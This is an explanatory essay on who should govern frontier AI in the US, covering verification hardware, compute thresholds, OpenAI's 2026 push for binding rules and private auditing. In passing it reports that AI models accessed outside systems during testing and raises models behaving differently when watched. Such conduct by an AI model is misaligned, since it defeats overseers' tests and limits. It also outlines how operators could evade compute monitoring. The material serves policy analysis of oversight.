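# Trust in Technology or Trust in Institutions: How Silicon Valley and Washington Differ on Governing Frontier AI

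## What the disagreement is about and who takes part

The governance of frontier AI is the set of rules, checks and incentives that affect the companies training *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies are called *developers*, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. US bills often use computing power to decide which developers to cover. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only those that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. People who agree that such models carry serious risks still disagree about what should keep those risks in check. For example, when a developer announces that its new model is safe to release, they disagree about what would justify believing it.

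The developer will probably point to its *evaluations*, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it stops when told to. The developer may also describe its *technical safeguards*, the measures it builds into the model or the systems around it to prevent or detect harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests or an isolated environment for testing. This work may all be excellent, but someone had to decide which dangers to test for and what score counts as too dangerous. If the person who ran the tests has a bonus that depends on the launch date, an outsider may wonder how hard the tests were. And if the score had come out badly, someone would have needed the power to hold the model back against the wishes of people who had spent heavily on it.

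Governing frontier AI requires deciding who sets the standards, who checks that developers meet them, and who can compel them to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks (Lehane, 2026). There are five competing answers to the question of who should do each job.

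| Answer | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | Engineers, in a specification | Anyone able to run the measurement or verify the proof | Nobody, unless a person with authority requires the tool |
| Private assurance | Auditors, certifiers and insurers, sometimes under a public licence | The same bodies, often at the developer's expense | Customers and insurers who refuse business; the state, where it requires an audit |
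| Self-policing under existing law | The developer | The developer's staff and any outsiders it invites | The developer's management; courts and agencies afterwards, under general law |
| Public agencies | The legislature and the agency | The agency's staff, or auditors it accepts | The agency |
| Courts | Legislatures and judges, often case by case | Opposing lawyers and their experts, usually after harm | The court |

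*Technical verification* means checking a claim about an AI system by cryptography, hardware or measurement, so that others rely less on the developer's word. An *audit* is a structured check by an outsider of whether a developer's systems and practices meet a stated standard. It covers more than an evaluation because the auditor can examine the company as well as the model, including who has access to the model and what happens when an employee raises a concern. *Private assurance* covers audits, certification and insurance from private bodies. California's SB 813 calls a private auditor with state-approved credentials an *independent verification organization*, or IVO.

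*Self-policing* means that a developer sets and enforces its own safety measures, with no legal penalty for failing to follow them. A public body has *binding powers* if it can legally demand information, order changes, fine a company or stop a release. The government bodies that test frontier models are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A body can test models without having any binding powers. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and a *safe harbour* protects those who meet a standard from some of that liability.

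Hardly anyone defends one row of the table by itself. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports requiring audits for all frontier developers, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. That proposal combines the auditors from the second row with the mandate from the fourth. People disagree mainly about which row to rely on when the others fail.

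In the United States, people also disagree about whether the state or federal government should do the compelling. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under *floor preemption*, federal law displaces only weaker state laws, and a state may still require more than Congress does. The stakes are considerable because states are already passing many AI laws. The tech industry's trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, Broadband Breakfast reports. A developer that wants one national rulebook and a state legislator who wants to keep a strong local law may agree on every row of the table and still oppose each other on preemption.

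### Trust, and grounds to rely

"Trust" is an imprecise word for what the people in this debate want. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished it from reliance. An alarm clock that fails only disappoints the person relying on it, while a friend who breaks a promise betrays that person's trust. In Baier's view, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone means leaving them some discretion, which makes betrayal possible. People who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them in this sense, just as a safety inspector does not trust the operator of a chemical plant.

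On this reading, most of the approaches in the table aim to give people grounds to rely on a developer while trusting it less. Self-policing is the exception because it leaves the company its discretion and so requires the most trust. Its defenders answer that reputation and the threat of lawsuits also provide some grounds for reliance.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people place trust intelligently when they can judge others' competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's national assessment of research. A person or organization can have one of these qualities without the others, so evidence that settles one doubt may not settle the rest. For example, a developer may report its test results honestly but lack the competence to contain what it has built, and a public agency may be scrupulous but have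 nobody on staff who can read the results.

"Trust in technology" can also be misread. It usually means wanting to trust people less, and rarely means trusting the AI model, whose trustworthiness is in question. The clearest precedent is bitcoin, whose anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, promised electronic payments "without relying on trust". The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), he wrote that bitcoin removes some trusted middlemen, but its users still have to trust bitcoin and everything about it. In a passage that Amer, a computer engineer at Santa Clara University, quotes in his reply, Schneier says that blockchain shifts some of the trust in people and institutions to trust in technology.

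The same shift would happen with frontier AI. If a chip could sign a tamper-proof record of which model ran on it and when, a regulator would not have to take the developer's word that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. The regulator would instead rely on the chip's maker, whoever wrote the signing code, and the people who decided what the record should contain, so the question of who sets the standard would remain. This may still be a large improvement. A chip designer with no stake in a particular launch is a better party to depend on than the company launching the model, and outsiders can inspect the signing code but not the company's intentions.

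The legal scholar Kevin Werbach distinguishes four kinds of trust that help describe such trades: peer-to-peer trust, "Leviathan" trust in institutions and contracts, trust in an intermediary such as a credit card company, and distributed trust in a system whose members need not trust one another. Schneier used these categories in a talk, as the Linux Foundation's *How Blockchain Changes the Nature of Trust* reports. Agencies and courts fall under Leviathan trust and auditors under intermediary trust, while the most ambitious technical proposals aim for distributed trust.

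### Where the two-coast picture comes from

Commentators often sort these positions by geography, saying that engineers in California trust the technology they can build and lawyers in Washington trust the laws they can enact. This account predates ChatGPT, and an early version came out of an argument about defence.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the split between Silicon Valley and Washington the "suit-hoodie divide". In *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, she traces it to different views of the role of government, how change happens and what makes a career meaningful. She and Kevin Childs reported in *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat* (Defense One, 2018) that Congress had 222 lawyers and eight engineers, and that the 25 members of the Senate Armed Services Committee included 17 lawyers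 and one engineer.

Their best illustration is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in April 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook sustained a business whose users pay nothing, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads. Technologists were amazed at how little the senators knew, while policymakers were amazed at how little thought Facebook had given to people who might use its product to do harm. In O'Neill's terms, each side saw evidence that the other lacked competence.

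In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Will Rinehart (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applied the contrast to AI and described "two cultures". In his account, people in Washington and the statehouses approach AI through regulatory scope, legislation and litigation, while people in San Francisco focus on safety, risk and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He complained that the San Francisco group does not know the law. In roughly a dozen conversations, he had met only one person who knew about the First Amendment problems he sees in AI regulation, and that person had read about them in Rinehart's own work.

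A year earlier the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had published the opposite complaint. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argued that officials had handed AI policy to technologists. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. His main example is a task force on giving researchers access to computing power, which Congress had ordered technical experts to lead. Its 104-page report had two paragraphs on the shape of the economic problem it was meant to solve.

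By April 2026, the discussion had turned to who holds power. In Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, says, "Both coasts think that they're in charge." He adds that Silicon Valley's power now rivals a government's, and calls the present dispute the first large fight over who is in control.

The idea that one coast trusts technology and the other trusts institutions has less support in this literature than the labels suggest. Zegart says that culture is "squishy" and hard to measure, and the divide she described was largely about whether engineers would work with the Pentagon, not who should oversee them. She describes a Washington run by lawyers, and Mittelsteadt describes one run by technologists. Both can be right only because she counted Congress and he counted advisory bodies. Rinehart's account fits the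 labels least well, since it shows that the coasts had already begun to exchange positions two years before the events of autumn 2026. The people from the tech world who came to see him had looked at what AI could do, become frightened, and wanted guardrails in law, while the Washington analyst wanted to press "the pedal on progress".

### The factions behind the labels

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security and Silicon Valley* (2019), Zegart warns students that it is hard to paint Silicon Valley "with one big brush". On AI policy, Silicon Valley includes at least four distinct groups.

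The frontier labs do not agree among themselves. Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia and trade groups for other large tech firms have resisted them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

**Investors** in start-ups mostly want less regulation. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that many of them suspect the labs' warnings are a ploy to lock in rules that favour the biggest companies. They fear *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees.

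**Safety researchers** range from Purser, who wants audits, to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the superintelligence race to Russian roulette. Some work inside the labs, while others work to oppose them.

**Open-model firms** publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. They cannot monitor its use or recall it afterwards, so they may be unable to follow a rule that suits a company selling access through its own servers. Rinehart found that safety advocates disagreed on whether openness worsens the danger or helps to correct it. JD Vance, then a senator, and Lina Khan, then the Democratic chair of the Federal Trade Commission, favoured open models for the sake of competition.

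Silicon Valley donors also fund both sides, and much of the election contest over AI regulation was between them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic put about $40 million into groups linked to Public First, which opposes Leading the Future, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report relaying an investigation by Politico. By the report's figures, groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's supporters in the 2026 midterm elections, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

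Washington is at least as divided. The **White House** has generally opposed new laws, but it has sometimes intervened. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in June 2026 executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Transformer lists the White House's connections to the tech industry: David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, is a technology investor, the adviser Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios came from the AI company Scale. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder backs work on catastrophic AI risk and had a network of fellows and grantees around the Biden administration.

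**Members of Congress** hold nearly every position in the debate. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have worked on a narrower plan under which companies would test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that the labs don't need help from Congress to slow themselves down. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, but some of their incoming committee leaders soon lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

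Agencies have mixed duties. The Commerce Department decides which AI chips American firms may sell to China and houses CAISI, which tests models for danger. The military and the intelligence services are customers of the tech sector. A former chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, writing for the think tank CNAS (2026), recalls a divide between the agency and the sector that took time to develop and to heal. Some of the most active lawmakers work in neither Washington nor Silicon Valley. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, opposes broad federal preemption and wants AI companies to publish safety protocols.

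Faith in regulation is a better dividing line. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, separate "regulation optimists", who think government can write rules that match the risks, from "regulation skeptics", who expect the rules to protect established companies from competition. Their main example is a UK Parliament report that cites both Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm led by a famous libertarian, and the Open Markets Institute, an intellectual home of the campaign to break up big tech companies, on the danger of regulatory capture. Dividing the participants by coast or party would not group these two together.

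"Silicon Valley" and "Washington" are still useful names for two habits of thought. People with the Silicon Valley habit look for a mechanism that makes misconduct difficult or visible, while those with the Washington habit look for someone accountable who has the power to say no. Many people have both habits, and either can be found in either place.

### September 2026: a developer asks for binding law

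OpenAI's change of position shows that being based in Silicon Valley or Washington is now a poor guide to a participant's views on regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By June 2026 it was proposing a national framework that would build on state safety laws and strengthen CAISI. It said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards*, 2026). In August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer regulations.

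Lehane made the full request on 9 September, writing that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that the United States needs mandatory national rules that scale with a model's capabilities. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the announcement followed several incidents in which AI models, including OpenAI's, had accessed outside systems during testing.

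Lehane said that democratically accountable bodies should set the standard, independent assessors should check that companies meet it, and federal law should compel them to. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to converge on common safeguards that it could later adopt, a route he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that day, and he admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also promised more technical work on alignment and monitoring, voluntary industry standards, and a slowdown of OpenAI's own development where the risk became unacceptable. Together, these positions cover every row in the table except liability in the courts.

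Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI stood to gain from the law it wanted. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that rich laboratories already do everything on the list, so the law would be easy for OpenAI to meet but a barrier to smaller rivals. It also noted that Leading the Future, which Brockman personally helped fund, was campaigning against state AI rules while OpenAI's policy staff endorsed some. Lehane's text partly meets the first objection, because he would confine the duties to the handful of well-resourced labs at the frontier. That would exempt start-ups far from the frontier, but the barrier would remain for any trying to reach it.

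Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). According to Basu, Sacks replied that labs worried about the pace could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Within weeks, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

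Lawmakers of both parties who wanted a law complained that company officials welcomed the idea of regulation but were unhelpful on the details, according to *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from OpenAI's home state, said that the company had been "playing games" after it backed out of testifying at a hearing. Lehane replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively in dozens of meetings. A senior Democratic aide agreed that it was accessible and honest about its disagreements, but found the industry as a whole slow and indecisive. Supporting regulation in general commits a company to very little, so the clauses OpenAI accepts once a bill is moving will be better evidence of what it wants. The president could also veto any such bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House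 and 56 in the Senate from January, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

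## The case for technical tools

People who favour technical tools usually complain that institutions are slow and that the companies they oversee can capture them. A legislature may take years to pass a rule, and an agency then needs time to hire staff and enforce it. A technical check works as fast as the system it runs on. It also applies the same test to every company, whatever its size or political connections, as long as nobody has built in an exception.

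Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes both complaints in *d/acc* (2025). His example of slow law is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. He calls it "overfitted to the present-day situation", because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model about as good as the best for about $6 million. He also worries about whoever is at the centre of a system of control, since "the center is often itself the source of risk". Safety laws tend to exempt a government's own military, and Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

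A legal order can affect more people than it targets when no one has the technical means to apply it precisely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user (Internet Governance Project, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. A working identity check would have let Anthropic block only the users the order covered.

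### Safeguards, verification and defence

Safeguards such as filters and monitors are built into the product, and verification lets outsiders check the developer's claims about it. Defensive technology makes people and computers harder to harm, whichever model an attacker uses.

Nearly everyone in this debate wants safeguards, but safeguards do little to constrain the developer, who designs them, decides how strict they should be and can switch them off. They can also fail, as the testing incidents of 2026 showed. Customers and regulators therefore need some way to check a safeguard before relying on it.

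Defensive technology avoids that problem, because an air filter removes a virus regardless of who released it or which model helped them. This is the idea behind "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin proposed it in November 2023 in reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to the d/acc research group's *Introduction*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology should advance quickly, but wants to favour inventions that help defenders more than attackers and do not give a central authority more power. He thinks these aims support each other, because when defence is hard, people turn to a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently.

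Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the virus within a day or so of its sequencing, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open-source instructions. If 60% of people then wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, the outbreak dies out. For AI, he lists three ways a hostile system could take over and a defence for each: hacking (secure software), engineered plagues (public health technology) and mass persuasion (better tools for judging information). Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. His incubator, Entrepreneur First, started a programme for companies working on it, according to 80,000 Hours.

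AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling. They told him that all this might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that there is not enough time if superintelligence is only six years away. He answers that he would first make people liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, add a pause button to hardware. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the three bodies could not stop one country's chips and spare another's. In an emergency, the pause is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in five years.

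### How verification works

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on developers to go beyond non-binding ethical principles and make claims that others could test. It also provided the usual way of sorting these methods, into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms, such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws, change people's incentives. Software mechanisms, such as audit trails, provide evidence about a particular system. Hardware mechanisms, such as secure chips and precise measurement of computing power, provide evidence about what ran on the machines.

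Brundage and his co-authors did not expect hardware to be enough. They wrote in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Hardware proposals since then have used a small set of techniques.

A developer can commit to a specific model without releasing it. A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights. The developer runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string, which does not reveal the weights. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, so the developer cannot later pass off a different model as the original.

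The developer or auditor records the hash in a tamper-evident log, in which each new entry includes a hash of the entries before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match, and anyone who kept a copy can tell.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a processor with encrypted memory. Even the owner of the machine cannot read or change what runs inside, unless the hardware has a flaw.

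Remote attestation lets a distant computer check what software a chip has loaded. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key. The distant computer can then check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) uses the standard names for the parties. The "attester" supplies the evidence, the "verifier" checks it, and the "relying party" depends on the answer. For frontier AI, these might be the developer's server, an auditor's software and a regulator.

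In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A chip in Beijing would need about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be nearby unless someone had stolen its signing key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

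### An audit that follows the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined most of these techniques in a working prototype. Their procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on a set of test questions and the code that will run them. The auditor could be one of the private bodies that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights into a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The auditor cannot steal the model, and the developer cannot see the questions and train the model to answer them.
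3. The enclave hashes the weights, the code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Suppose that the hash of the weights begins with 7f3a.
4. Months later, a customer connects to the developer's server. An enclave there loads the model and hashes its weights, and it stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. The customer receives an answer with a signed statement linking it to model 7f3a and its score.

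If the hardware is sound, the customer knows that the answer comes from the same weights the auditor tested and that the developer has not altered the score. The developer cannot submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells. The check would also catch mistakes, such as an engineer installing the wrong version.

A matching hash does not show that the test was any good. It also does not show that the model behaves the same way with customers as it did with the auditor, because identical weights can behave differently in different circumstances. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in ordinary use.

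A model that can only answer questions becomes more dangerous if the developer connects it to the internet and lets it run programs, even though its weights stay the same. The customer also learns about only one server, and the developer may be running an untested model on another for its own research.

Updates pose a more ordinary problem. Any retraining changes the model's hash, whether it fixes a typo or removes a safety behavior, so either the auditor tests every version or someone decides which changes are too small to require a new test.

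The prototype was also far from frontier scale. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced fewer than two tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the enclave, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The researchers expect that an enclave on a suitable graphics chip could cut the extra cost to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their system can prove which original a compressed copy came from. But if a developer has the copy audited and sells the original, customers are using a model that nobody tested and that may perform differently, as it did here.

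### Counting computing power

A regulator also has to know which models to examine. Many proposals use *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, because it is hard to hide. Ansari gives three reasons for this choice: large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Ideas and data quality are much harder to measure.

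The threshold of 10^26 operations in several US bills shows the scale. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

On 30,000 chips, the run takes about 2,300 hours, or 96 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and works at 40% of that speed without breakdowns. Doubling the speed or number of chips would halve the time, but no plausible change to these assumptions puts the run within reach of a hobbyist. A developer who rented the chips from ten cloud companies to avoid attention would still need nearly 7 million chip-hours from each, and those companies already record chip-hours for billing.

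The records are useful mainly when operators aren't trying to cheat. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The H100 has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

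Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if operations are counted perfectly. Suppose that new training methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A model that used to require 10^26 operations would then need only 5 × 10^25, which would take 48 days on the same chips, and the rule would not apply. The largest training runs have also been doubling in size about every six months, according to Ansari. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more developers that spend heavily, but misses efficient ones whose models may be just as dangerous.

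Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computing power a model uses after training, when it works longer on a question or tries many answers and keeps the best. Developers can also get around the threshold by teaching a small model to imitate a large one, or by training a model to just below the limit, then enlarging it and continuing. These loopholes matter less for Buterin's pause button, because cutting the world's supply of computing power would slow efficient and inefficient developers alike. Compute may therefore be better suited to limiting development than to sorting safe models from dangerous ones.

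### Which tools exist

Proposals often describe early designs as confidently as finished products. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for enforcing a treaty were the least developed. The table covers the main mechanisms as of early December 2026.

| Tool | What it could establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and power meters | Roughly how much computing someone used | In use, but untested against serious evasion |
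| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | In commercial use for some Nvidia chips |
| Audits inside an enclave | Which weights received which score | Prototype on a small model |
| Tamper-resistant meters on AI chips | How many operations a chip performed | Ordinary counters exist; secure ones do not |
| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared data and process | Early research protocols |
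| Network taps on AI clusters | Whether a cluster did only the work its owner declared | Design |
| Guarantee processors | Whether a chip followed a set of rules | Design |
| Training runs that need several governments' keys | That all of them approved the run | Concept, with no prototype |

Location checks have moved fastest. In December 2025, Nvidia had not yet released its version, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is enough for three clusters of the size in the calculation above. Fleet Intelligence combines signal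 delay with server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

Enclaves are harder to use for the largest models. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, but Schnabl and colleagues found in 2025 that an enclave on Nvidia's H100 could not span multiple chips. Nvidia had said it would add this capability in a later generation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still judged enclaves practical only for smaller models.

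The most ambitious design is the *guarantee processor*, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second, open-source processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it could observe all data and instructions going in and out. It could report what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), reporting requires only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, while blocking requires one that destroys the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules. The designers are confident that some version is feasible but say strong physical security could take several years.

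The wait may be the biggest practical problem. Ansari cites an estimate that meters on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Even if chipmakers had started in early 2026, the meters would not be common until sometime between late 2031 and 2034, which is too late to help if dangerous AI arrives in 2028.

Employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in July 2026 in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for "automated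 AI development", meaning AI systems that build better AI (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause in the letter (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted outside help. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down together. Verification could change that by letting each lab check whether the others had kept an agreement to slow down.

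The Internet Governance Project calls the letter incoherent, because a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. That is a fair criticism of the politics, but it is less damaging to the research, since verification is designed for parties that distrust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a design, so far only schematic, for devices that would record an AI cluster's traffic without requiring two rivals to trust the same processor.

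### Who must still be trusted

The most obvious candidate is the chipmaker. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX enclaves, and a chip with a leaked key can sign false statements. The maker's interests matter too, since Nvidia both runs the location checks and profits from selling the chips. Washington and Beijing have opposite reasons to doubt the company. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, which Nvidia denies.

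Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also raises the risk of leaking the model's weights, because breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to expose them.

A different danger is that any one of the three bodies holding the keys in Buterin's scheme could shut down the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. The scheme needs all three signatures every week. Ansari expects many states to reject any power to switch off their chips remotely, even if it works perfectly.

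Somebody must also choose the rule and respond when a check fails. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that proving a model used fewer than X operations does not show that X was the right limit. Alarms can also be ambiguous. A power meter cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Nvidia has not disclosed what it will do to a customer that breaks its new rules, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Those rules also cover only some companies outside the United States, so whether a technical check treats everyone alike depends on who has to install it.

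Advocates can accept all of this and still prefer relying on a chip design, which experts can examine once for everyone, to relying on the developer's word about every training run. Individual chips also do not have to be tamper-proof. Suppose a developer wants to hide a tenth of the work done on 30,000 chips and tampers with 3,000 of them. If inspectors open 30 chips at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one that shows signs of tampering (1 − 0.9^30). Ansari favours this standard, which resembles the one international inspectors apply to nuclear material.

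That calculation only works for chips the inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking declared ones, and they doubt that chip-based methods would yet stop a determined cheat in either case. Three of the six layers of verification they propose use technology: security features on chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which governments could set up soonest, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

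## The case for private auditors, certifiers and insurers

Choosing a rule for a chip to enforce, or deciding what to do when a check fails, takes people who understand frontier models. Companies hold much of that expertise, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier safety law, SB 53. The report also argues that, because AI changes so fast, a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks.

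Supporters of private assurance want the law to set how much harm is acceptable and private assessors to choose the tests. Public tolerance for harm changes slowly, while tests may need replacing every few months. An agency that has written a test into a regulation usually has to repeat the rulemaking to change it, but an auditor can switch to a better test within a week. SB 813, a California bill that contains no tests, still took more than 18 months to pass.

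Supporters also expect competition to improve the tests, because an auditor that finds dangerous abilities faster or more reliably should win clients. But an auditor can also win clients by being lenient, so any version of the idea needs a way to punish leniency.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which argues that legislatures lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical requirements, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Their alternative has four steps.

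1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private firms apply for licences to act as regulators, and each has to show that its methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one to hire.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

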